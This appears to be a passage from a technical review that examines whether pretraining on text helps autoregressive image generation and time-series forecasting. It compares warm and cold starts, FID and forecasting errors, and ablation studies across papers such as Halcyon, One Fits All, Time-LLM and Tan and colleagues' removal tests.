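A *γ* above 1 makes the picture follow the caption more closely, but if it is too high, objects lose their structure.

The usual measure of quality is a Fréchet distance. A pretrained image network turns a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones into vectors, and the experimenter compares the means *μ* and covariances *Σ* of the two sets:

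distance = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

A lower Fréchet distance is better. The best-known version is FID, and gFD (generation Fréchet distance) is the version for GPIC, a collection of 100 million captioned images. Both compare whole sets of images, so a model can score well even if its images match their captions only loosely.

### The 2023 null result

Zhang, McKinzie and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Language Models Do Not Help Auto-regressive Text-to-Image Generation*, started with a billion-weight model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of text. They added 16,384 image tokens to its vocabulary and trained it on 100 billion tokens from 134 million captioned images. A second network of the same design started from random weights.

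The two losses stayed close for the whole run, and the final FIDs were 12.21 for the warm start and 12.27 for the cold start. Changing the learning rate between 0.00005 and 0.0003 did not alter the conclusion. The warm start also did not speed up training, although it had for TWIST's speech models.

Zhang and colleagues then measured the loss on image tokens and caption tokens separately. On image tokens, the warm and cold starts did not differ at any stage. On caption tokens, the warm start had a much lower loss at first, but the cold start soon caught up because captions are much simpler than the text that language models normally train on. The early lead on captions also had little effect on the total loss, since an image has about 30 times as many tokens as its caption.

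Training on captions also damaged the model's language ability. After 5 billion tokens, 5% of the run, it could no longer continue a list of English words and their French translations. Given "cheese", it wrote "I love cheese", where it had earlier written "fromage". Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the simplicity of the captions and their small share of the tokens. Training did little to preserve abilities that neither the captions nor the images required.

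To test image tokens alone, Zhang and colleagues removed the captions. Networks that started from text-trained weights and from random weights again reached the same loss. Freezing any part of the text-trained network made the loss worse, which they take as a sign that text and images need different weights. That inference is weak. On photographs, frozen GPT-2 also did worse than full training, yet it beat a frozen copy with random weights, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their frozen networks with random ones.

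They also tried to match image tokens with words directly. They averaged the token vectors in each picture and the word vectors in its caption, then trained only the image vectors so that each picture's average would be closest to its own caption's. The loss soon stopped falling. The words nearest to each image token were mostly meaningless fragments, and starting the generator from these image vectors did not improve it.

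This test is hard to pass because averaging discards each token's position in the picture. In a picture 256 pixels wide, each token stands for a square of about eight by eight pixels. A square that small may show brown fur or a blurred edge, but it takes the arrangement of many squares to show a dog. The test is good evidence that single image tokens do not behave like words, but it does not rule out that whole pictures share meaning with text.

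### The 2026 test with a fixed budget

Zhang and colleagues used one language model, so developers could reasonably wonder whether a better one would help. In October 2026, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues returned to the question in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling without Language Pretraining*, with a family of models called Halcyon. They trained every part from scratch, including both tokenizers, and trained the models on each of GPIC's 100 million captioned images once.

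In the first experiment, a Halcyon model with 0.52 billion weights spent the first part of its training on web text alone and the rest on captioned images. The total computation stayed the same except in the last row of the table, where the model trained on text and then on all the images, which took 1.5 times as much.

| Share of training on text alone | Text tokens (billions) | Image tokens (billions) | Loss per image token | gFD |
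|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 102 | 8.366 | 48.0 |
| 10% | 16 | 92 | 8.382 | 51.6 |
| 20% | 29 | 82 | 8.388 | 52.8 |
| 50% | 66 | 51 | 8.451 | 65.1 |
| Extra text, then all the images | 68 | 102 | 8.371 | 49.2 |

The 10%, 20% and 50% rows show that text is a poor use of a limited budget, but they can't show that it is useless, because those models also saw fewer images. The model in the last row saw the full set of images, and 64 billion extra text tokens still brought no improvement.

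The language model in the first experiment was weak, with half a billion weights and 64 billion training tokens, so the second experiment used a much better one. Chandrasegaran and colleagues took the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3, which had trained on 36 trillion text tokens, added image tokens to its vocabulary and trained it on GPIC. It reached a gFD of 47.8. The same architecture trained from random weights reached 46.6 and had a lower image loss throughout training.

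A high learning rate might have erased what Qwen3 had learned, so they repeated the warm start at 0.0001 instead of 0.00075. This version predicted captions better than any other network in the comparison, but it generated the worst images, and its gFD rose to 63.6. The learning-rate objection that Rothermel and colleagues raised against the GPT-2 experiments applies less here, because the warm start was tried at two rates and the cold start at only one. A rate between the two might still have helped the warm start a little.

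Halcyon also did well against systems that use a separate pretrained language model to encode the caption. Its 1.6-billion-weight version reached 35.3, compared with 41.0 for a system built on a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3, and used 275 times less computation. The 275-fold saving includes the computation used to train Qwen3, which a developer who downloads the model doesn't have to repeat. The systems also differ in too many ways to isolate the language model's effect. Replacing only the image tokenizer in LlamaGen, one of the rival systems, cut its gFD from 147.0 to 63.3.

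A narrower comparison within LlamaGen suggests that a larger pretrained language model helps slightly when it stays separate from the image generator. Replacing the caption encoder of 1.22 billion weights with one of 0.11 billion worsened gFD from 63.3 to 66.7 and lowered the GenEval score from 30.5 to 28.5. GenEval checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear in the image.

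Chandrasegaran and colleagues caution that they used one dataset, small pictures and, in the controlled experiments, networks of about half a billion weights.

### Generators that start from language models

Many developers start from a language model anyway, and several report that it helps. Few of them ran the control that would show it.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleAR*, trained an image generator with Qwen's architecture on 43 million images, starting either from Qwen's pretrained weights or from scratch. On DPG-Bench, a test of long, detailed prompts, the pretrained version scored 70.52 and the version trained from scratch scored 69.43. They consider the difference unremarkable, and suggest that the prompts were too simple to require much language knowledge or that the model had lost its language knowledge during training.

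The second possibility is easier to fix. Wu and colleagues added 60 billion tokens of ordinary text to their generators' training data, and the damage to language was smaller in larger models. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, the one-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 62.7 after further training on text alone and 55.0 after training on text and images. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the scores were 79.2 and 79.7.

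A model that keeps its language ability might also draw things that a prompt only implies. WISE tests this with prompts such as one asking for Einstein's favourite musical instrument, which requires knowing that it was the violin. The 7-billion-weight Liquid scored 0.41. Other models that both read and generate images scored between 0.10 and 0.39, and the best dedicated image generator scored 0.50. Knowledge learned from text ought to help on this task, but Wu and colleagues compared different systems trained on different images, so the scores don't isolate its effect. Their claim that starting from a language model cuts training costs by a factor of 100 has the same weakness, because they compared Liquid with Meta's Chameleon rather than with their own network started from random weights.

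*Unified Autoregressive Visual Generation and Understanding with Continuous Tokens* (2025) reports a much lower FID when the generator starts from Gemma 2 than from the weaker Gemma 1. The two models differ in more than language ability, and comparing two pretrained models can't show that either beats random weights. *MODUS* (2026) compares a warm start with a cold start. The cold start learned more slowly and ended with worse results on most tasks, but the warm start came from BAGEL, a model that had already trained on images.

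*Lumina-DiMOO* (Xin, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-weight model that starts with every image token hidden and fills them in over several steps, many at a time. When training started from LLaDA, a language model that works the same way, the model learned to draw and describe pictures. When it started from random weights, it learned neither, and its updates often became very large. But this experiment skipped Lumina-DiMOO's pretraining stage and used only 10 million examples, with the same settings for both starts. A random network of that size would probably fail under those conditions, however much or little language pretraining helps with images. *Lumina-mGPT 2.0* (2025), from the same line of models, instead abandoned its predecessor's pretrained Chameleon weights and trained from random ones, partly to avoid inheriting biases that might hurt its images.

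### Text alongside images

The strongest contrary evidence comes from models that learn text and images together from the start. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford held the image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of web text. Every measure of image generation improved as the text increased. Tong, Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026). At equal computation, their joint model reached an FID of 39.3 (lower is better), against 41.5 for a model trained only to generate images.

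Most of these models generate pictures by diffusion, which turns noise into an image in steps, so they don't directly repeat the tests on discrete tokens. When image training starts seems to matter more than that difference. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also fixed the total at a trillion tokens, and trained on 200 to 800 billion tokens of pure text before adding images. Image quality fell steadily as the text phase grew. Part of the drop comes from having less image data, as in Halcyon's fixed-budget runs. But when every network got the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text phase, those with longer text phases still attended less to image tokens, and their layers reserved for images were less active. The researchers call this vision laziness.

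Replacing some of the training images with text could improve image generation. With a trillion tokens in total, increasing the share of text from 10% to 50% raised the GenEval score from 0.148 to 0.219, whereas Halcyon got worse whenever text replaced images. This may be because Halcyon saw each image only once, so more text meant fewer distinct images. The other model had about 350 million captioned images and would have gone through them several times at the 10% setting, so it lost less by seeing them fewer times.

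It is unclear what the model learned from the text, though. An invented language, in which each word is a single letter repeated a few times, lowered the image loss more than web text did. Pictures of plain coloured backgrounds also improved the prediction of real text. A language of repeated letters has no facts or grammar for the model to learn, so at least part of the benefit must come from how the network trains. The effect was small, since image loss fell by only 2% to 3% when the model worked on raw pixels, and each result comes from one random seed.

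The benefit of text also depended on separate feedforward layers for text and images. When the two shared every layer, as they do in Halcyon and in Zhang and colleagues' model, the same mixture made both worse. A standard language model with image tokens added to its vocabulary may therefore miss some of this benefit.

The choice of image representation matters more for prompts that need knowledge. On the WISE benchmark, Tong and colleagues' models scored three to four times higher with SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained on captions, than with encoders trained only to compress images. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that image tokens closer in meaning to words might give a different result.

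### Why speech units differ from image tokens

To a language model, speech units and image tokens are both arbitrary numbers with new, random vectors. A single speech unit has no more meaning than a single image token, and would probably also fail Zhang and colleagues' matching test. But a sequence of speech units spells out a sentence, so after the sounds of "she poured a cup of", the sounds of "tea" are likely, for reasons a text model has already learned. In an image, the square after a square of blue sky is probably blue, and the square directly above it, 32 tokens back, helps predict it more than anything in written English.

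The caption adds language to the sequence but helps the model little in predicting the image. In the 0.52-billion-weight Halcyon, the average loss per image token was 8.428 without a caption and 8.366 with one, a reduction of less than 1%. The remaining loss concerns details like texture and lighting that captions rarely mention. A text-trained model could therefore read the caption much better than a new one and barely change the average. For the same reason, the loss is a poor measure of whether a picture shows what the user asked for, so the equal losses in the 2023 experiment are weak evidence about performance on difficult prompts.

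The mismatch between images and language seems to hurt transfer in both directions, since a speech model started from image-trained weights also did worse than one started from random weights. Starting from text-trained weights has nevertheless brought small gains in image classification. A generator needs pretraining less than a classifier does because it learns to predict about a thousand tokens per photograph, while a classifier learns from one label.

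If text weights help because of shared words, they should help with images that contain writing. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) supports this for reading images, but not for generating them. It trained the same image encoder from text weights and from random weights on identical schedules. After 300 billion tokens, the version started from text weights scored 767.0 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and the version started from random weights scored 636.4. On a broader set of tasks, the gain was under a point. A matching test for generation would compare signs and posters drawn by models started from text weights and from random weights, but current tokenizers make the results hard to judge. Halcyon's tokenizer, like earlier ones, reproduces small letters poorly, so a model that has learned a word's spelling could still draw it illegibly.

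## Language models in time-series forecasting

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a household's electricity use each hour or a country's flu cases each week. The measurements contain no words, though a written description may accompany them. Since 2023, many researchers have put text-trained models inside forecasting systems. Others have removed the text model from those systems and found that the forecasts stay about as good.

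### From measurements to patches

Most of these systems process the data in the same way. The input might be 512 hourly readings of electricity use, or about three weeks of data. The program subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, saving both numbers to undo the scaling on the forecast. It then cuts the window into patches, for instance 16 patches of 32 readings, which a trained linear layer turns into vectors for the language model, as with patches of a photograph. An output layer joins the model's final vectors end to end and maps them to the whole forecast at once, such as the next 96 hours.

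Researchers had two main reasons to expect pretrained language models to help with forecasting. First, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *One Fits All*, pointed out that the largest collections of time series held less than 10 gigabytes, far less than the text available for pretraining, so they used a model already pretrained on plenty of data. Second, a language model can use a written description of the series. A prompt might mention that electricity demand peaks at noon, which a model given only three weeks of readings would have to infer.

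Forecasts are usually scored by mean squared error on rescaled data, where 0 is perfect and a forecast that always predicts the average gets roughly 1. The standard datasets cover weather, electricity use, road traffic and flu-like illness. Four more, known as ETT, record the load and oil temperature of electrical transformers.

### A frozen GPT-2 forecaster

Zhou and colleagues applied Lu and colleagues' frozen-transfer recipe to the first six layers of GPT-2. The table gives their average errors. PatchTST is a small transformer trained from scratch on patches, and DLinear is a simple linear model. The last two columns exclude the illness data, so errors are comparable only within a column.

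| Forecaster | All training data | 10% of it | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six frozen GPT-2 layers | 0.516 | 0.371 | 0.377 |
| Same system, no GPT-2 layers | 0.573 | 0.521 | 0.575 |
| PatchTST | 0.446 | 0.385 | 0.392 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 0.413 | 0.441 |

When trained on all the data, the GPT-2 forecaster did worse than PatchTST. Removing the GPT-2 layers made almost no difference on electricity (0.166 without them, 0.167 with them) or traffic (0.413 without them, 0.414 with them). With little training data, the GPT-2 forecaster beat the version without those layers by about 30%, but it beat PatchTST by only about 4%.

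The main text of *One Fits All* makes the benefit of pretraining look larger than this because it compares GPT-2 trained on all the data with controls trained on a tenth of it. On one ETT dataset, GPT-2 trained on all the data had an error of 0.427, while the control with random weights had an error of 1.326. GPT-2 trained on a tenth of the data had an error of 0.590.

The appendices allow a fairer comparison. This table covers another hourly ETT dataset, using 5% of the training data (about three weeks of readings).

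| Backbone | Next 96 hours | Next 192 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, frozen | 0.376 | 0.418 |
| BERT, frozen | 0.397 | 0.480 |
| BEiT (trained on images), frozen | 0.405 | 0.448 |
| GPT-2, all weights trained | 0.440 | 0.503 |
| Random weights, all trained | 0.465 | 0.614 |
| Random weights, frozen | 0.540 | 0.721 |
| No backbone layers | 0.551 | 0.765 |
| PatchTST | 0.401 | 0.452 |

Pretrained weights clearly beat random ones here, whether or not they were frozen. But three weeks of readings are far too few to train a six-layer GPT-2 from scratch, so the random network is a weak baseline. PatchTST is a stronger one, and it did 6% to 8% worse than frozen GPT-2. BEiT, which was pretrained on images, did about as well as PatchTST, so a backbone can be useful without having been trained on text. On an ETT dataset with readings every 15 minutes, pretrained and random weights performed about the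 same, and DLinear beat both.

### Attention as principal component analysis

Zhou and colleagues argue that the transfer works because training gives attention a general function close to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Keeping only the first few directions preserves the main pattern, such as a daily cycle, and discards small fluctuations.

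In simplified form, attention's output for the input vector *xᵢ* is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, where the proportions *Pᵢⱼ* come from the scores *xᵢᵀAxⱼ* and *A* is a matrix set by training. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on how strongly the layer's output can react to small changes in its input. One of the main terms in that limit grows with

Σᵢ |xᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ|²

They suppose that training favours stable layers and so makes this sum small. If *A* is small and the vectors centre on zero, the sum becomes approximately Σᵢ |xᵢ − XᵀXAxᵢ|², where *X* holds the input vectors as rows. Among matrices of rank *m*, the one that minimises it is

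A = (1/λ₁)v₁v₁ᵀ + … + (1/λₘ)vₘvₘᵀ

where *v₁* to *vₘ* are the *m* main directions of the data and each *λ* measures how much the data vary along its direction. With this *A*, the product *XᵀXA* keeps the part of each vector that lies along the main directions and drops the rest, which is what PCA does.

"One Fits All" reports the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different patches in each layer of GPT-2. In a randomly initialized GPT-2, it stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 in every layer. In the pretrained model, it rose above 0.9 by the last layer, and replacing attention with PCA produced the same rise.

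The argument leaves a gap in explaining transfer from text to time series. The main directions in the formula come from the data the layer was trained on, which for GPT-2 is text. The proof does not show that these directions suit the readings of an electricity meter, although the trained input layer might learn to line the patches up with them. Language models are also trained to predict the next word, not to be stable. The experiment shows that PCA makes the vectors alike in the way GPT-2 does, but not that GPT-2 forecasts well for that reason. If that were the reason, a forecaster could use PCA itself, which takes very little compute.

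Zhou and colleagues also suggest a form of general sequence processing, in which attention heads find an earlier token that matches the current one and copy what came after it.

### Time-LLM

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-LLM*, froze all of LLaMA-7B and tried to make the input series more like text. They combined LLaMA's word vectors into a small set of text prototypes, and a trained attention layer rewrote each patch of the series as a mixture of them. A patch that rises briefly and then falls steadily might become a mixture of prototypes for "short up" and "steady down". A written prompt before the patches describes the dataset and the task, and lists the window's minimum, maximum, median, trend and five strongest lags (the intervals at which the series tends to repeat).

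Jin and colleagues report errors 12% lower than the GPT-2 forecaster's and 1.4% lower than PatchTST's. The 12% is probably too high, because the scores they list for the GPT-2 forecaster on the four ETT datasets are identical to those Zhou and colleagues give for the version with no GPT-2 layers. With the six-layer scores instead, the average gain is about 8%, more than a third of which comes from the illness data.

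Removing the prompt raised errors by more than 8%, or by 19% with little training data. The most valuable part of the prompt was the list of statistics, which a forecaster with no language model could also receive. Jin and colleagues' main text gives the speed of a version without LLaMA (0.046 seconds per training step, against 0.517 with it) but not its accuracy, so it doesn't show how much LLaMA contributed to accuracy.

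### Forecasts written as digits

A language model can also forecast without any training on time series. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, wrote each series as a string of digits without decimal points and had GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B continue it. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split, so they put spaces between the digits to make each one its own token. They sampled about 20 continuations and used the median at each step as the forecast.

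Gruver and colleagues' method had the best or second-best average absolute error on three collections containing 29 datasets. It also did well on series too recent to have been in the models' training text. They attribute this to the models' bias toward simple and repetitive continuations, which suits data with daily or yearly cycles. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, partly because of how it tokenizes numbers and probably also because training on human feedback made its uncertainty estimates less reliable.

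Later tests were less favourable. Jin and colleagues ran the digit method with a 7-billion-weight model on the ETT datasets and got errors from 0.99 to 1.96, compared with 0.27 to 0.48 for Time-LLM trained on a different ETT dataset. Their model was much smaller than the ones Gruver and colleagues used, and the forecasts were long. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) prompted language models to forecast directly and reported errors from 1.0 to 8.1 on daily environmental data and some above 1,000 on weekly health data. The prompted models did much better on other data. The paper's proposed system uses the language model to steer a separate time-series model.

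### Removing the language model

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2 forecaster, Time-LLM, and CALF, which adapts GPT-2 with LoRA. They used the eight standard datasets and five others, including exchange rates, taxi rides and cash withdrawals. In three simpler versions of each system, they removed the language model, replaced it with one small attention layer, or replaced it with one small transformer block.

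| System | Cases where the best stripped-down version won, out of 26 | Training time on the weather data (minutes) | Training time without the language model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 | 3,003 | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| CALF | 22 | 12 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| GPT-2 forecaster | 19 | 152 | 16 to 24 |

Each dataset counts twice, once for squared and once for absolute error. The counts overstate the harm the language model does, because the stripped-down versions had three chances to win each case. If all four versions were equally good, one of the three would come first in about 19 or 20 cases. The GPT-2 forecaster's result is therefore what we would expect if GPT-2 made no difference. The forecaster had lower squared error than the version with no replacement layer on six datasets and higher on six, with one tie. Chance can't explain Time-LLM's result in this way.

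Time-LLM's defenders could reply that Tan and colleagues did not reproduce its original accuracy. On the illness data, their rerun had a squared error of 2.017, compared with the 1.435 that Jin and colleagues reported. The squared errors Jin and colleagues published were lower than those of the best stripped-down version on six of the eight standard datasets, though absolute errors were about even. Tan and colleagues ran the full systems with the original code and settings but adjusted the learning rate or batch size of some stripped-down versions, which may also have helped those versions.

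One test of pretraining in CALF replaced GPT-2's pretrained weights with random ones. Across 16 comparisons, the random network with all its weights trained was best in eight, pretrained GPT-2 with LoRA in three, and frozen pretrained GPT-2 in five. A frozen random GPT-2 was never best, but its squared errors were within about 3% of those of the frozen pretrained one. Pretrained weights therefore made little difference to CALF's accuracy.

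Next they shuffled the readings within each input window. A model that relies on time order should do much worse on shuffled data, and if GPT-2 or LLaMA adds skill with sequences, shuffling should hurt the full systems more than the stripped-down ones. On one hourly ETT dataset, shuffling raised every version's error by 50% to 69%, and the language models made no consistent difference. On the illness data, Time-LLM's error rose by 99%, compared with 73% to 77% for its stripped-down versions. This test is not very sensitive, because the output layer has separate weights for each patch position and so depends on order even without a language model.

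With 10% of the training data, CALF did better without GPT-2 in 12 of 14 comparisons. Time-LLM and its version without LLaMA were nearly even, with seven wins to six and one tie. LLaMA's largest wins were on the two hourly ETT datasets, where its squared error was 9% to 11% lower. The LLaMA scores came from the original paper, not a rerun, so those wins may reflect the same problem with reproduction.

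Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, extended the comparison to classification, anomaly detection and filling in missing values. They found that models as simple as linear regression often do about as well as language models, and traced the problem to poor matching between the vectors for time series and the vectors for words.

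### Gains from the rest of the pipeline

If the language model adds little, other parts of the system must produce most of the accuracy. One such part is normalisation, which handles series whose level drifts. A network trained on winter electricity use would otherwise receive unfamiliar values in summer, but after normalisation it only has to predict the curve's shape relative to the recent average. Many older forecasters that the new systems beat lacked this step.

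Patching shortens the sequence and lets each token represent a recognisable shape, such as a morning rise, instead of a single number. Results from Zhou and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much normalisation and patching help. With 5% of the data from one ETT dataset, an older transformer called Autoformer had an error of 0.232 over the next 96 readings. Adding normalisation lowered it to 0.224. PatchTST, which has both normalisation and patches but no language model, reached 0.206, and frozen GPT-2 reached 0.199. GPT-2's error was therefore 14% lower than Autoformer's, but PatchTST achieved about four fifths of that reduction without any text training.

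The output layer can forecast by itself. If a series repeats every 24 hours, a linear map can learn to copy the value from the same hour yesterday and adjust for the trend, which gives a good forecast of electricity use. The layer can also have many weights. Mapping 16 patches, each a vector of 768 numbers, to 96 future values takes about 1.2 million weights, all trained on the new data while the backbone stays frozen. DLinear, which is little more than a linear map, matched the GPT-2 forecaster on electricity (0.166 against 0.167).

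Tan and colleagues built a model from normalisation, patches, one attention layer and a linear output. It came first or second 34 times in their comparison, against 33 times for the three language-model systems combined. It did best on the smaller datasets.

### The defenders' replies

*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, a 2025 conference paper, compared models initialised with text-trained and random weights when training data are scarce. The text-trained models' error on held-out data kept falling smoothly long after the randomly initialised models' error had levelled off. This is evidence that text-trained weights give a lasting benefit, not only faster training, though a smaller network trained from scratch might still beat both, as PatchTST nearly beat GPT-2.

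Qiu and colleagues say that the language model matters most when the training data are large and varied. They trained on 55 datasets at once and tested on ten of those, plus seven not used in training. Their system used all 12 layers of GPT-2. One version froze GPT-2 and, much like Time-LLM, expressed the patches in terms of GPT-2's word vectors. The other fine-tuned GPT-2.

In the fine-tuned form, the pretrained network beat one that started from random weights on 12 of the 17 datasets. But the network that started from random weights beat the version without GPT-2 on 14 of the 17, including all seven unseen datasets. With this much data, much of the benefit therefore comes from having a large trainable transformer, whatever its starting weights. The random weights had to be trained to help, since a frozen random backbone did worse than no backbone.

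The replies disagree about when text weights help. Zhou and colleagues found the largest gains with little data, whereas Qiu and colleagues say that removing the language model has little effect when data is scarce and that an intact one becomes essential with more data. Part of the difference may come from the models each study used for comparison. Zhou and colleagues' randomly initialized networks were too large for a few weeks of readings, and Qiu and colleagues compared versions of a single system without including a separately tuned small forecaster. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also recommends holding the datasets, forecast lengths, data splits and random seeds constant, and reporting the uncertainty in the effect of adding the language model. None of the studies discussed here meets all of these conditions.

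The case for using a language model is stronger when text accompanies the time series. *Context-Aware Probabilistic Modeling with LLM for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes CAPTime, which gives a frozen language model both a series and related text. In the same kinds of test that Tan and colleagues ran, the pretrained model helped most on datasets that included text. CAPTime also has an encoder pretrained on time series, and replacing it with an untrained one made the forecasts worse, so not all of the gains from pretraining come from text. Tan and colleagues had also suggested that language models are better suited to tasks that combine text with time series.

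### Models pretrained on time series

Several groups have pretrained large models on time series, which gives developers a direct alternative to weights pretrained on text. Qiu and colleagues compared their frozen GPT-2 system with three of these models, Chronos, UniTS and Moirai, on the seven unseen datasets. The GPT-2 system had the lowest error on five, including solar power, where its error was 0.228 and the best of the three had 0.434. Moirai had slightly lower error on the other two.

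This comparison is less favourable to text training than it looks, because the systems differ in more than the use of text weights. The GPT-2 system received prompts with background information about each dataset, while the other models worked from numbers alone. It had also been pretrained on billions of time-series readings.

All three rivals date from 2024, and newer models have overtaken them. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews a series of models pretrained for forecasting that reached the best scores on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for general-purpose forecasters.

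Benchmark scores for such models need careful interpretation because the models may have been pretrained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 of these models had never appeared in any model's pretraining data. An overlap of 0.1% can change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points. The study therefore tests Google's TimesFM-3 on simulated series, which no model can have seen. Leakage of this kind can't explain GPT-2's wins in Qiu and colleagues' comparison, because it would have favoured the competing models.

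Some recent systems divide the work between a language model and a model pretrained on time series. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) connects the two and passes information both ways. For questions about heart recordings, it compresses 3,756 patches into 168 vectors that the language model reads alongside the question. For forecasting, the language model writes out its reasoning, and vectors from one of its layers feed into the time-series model, which makes the forecast. The language model no longer has to process the raw numbers as if they were words. The forecasts still depend on what it supplies, since taking the vectors from layer 24 instead of layer 32 raised the forecast error from 0.116 to 0.133.
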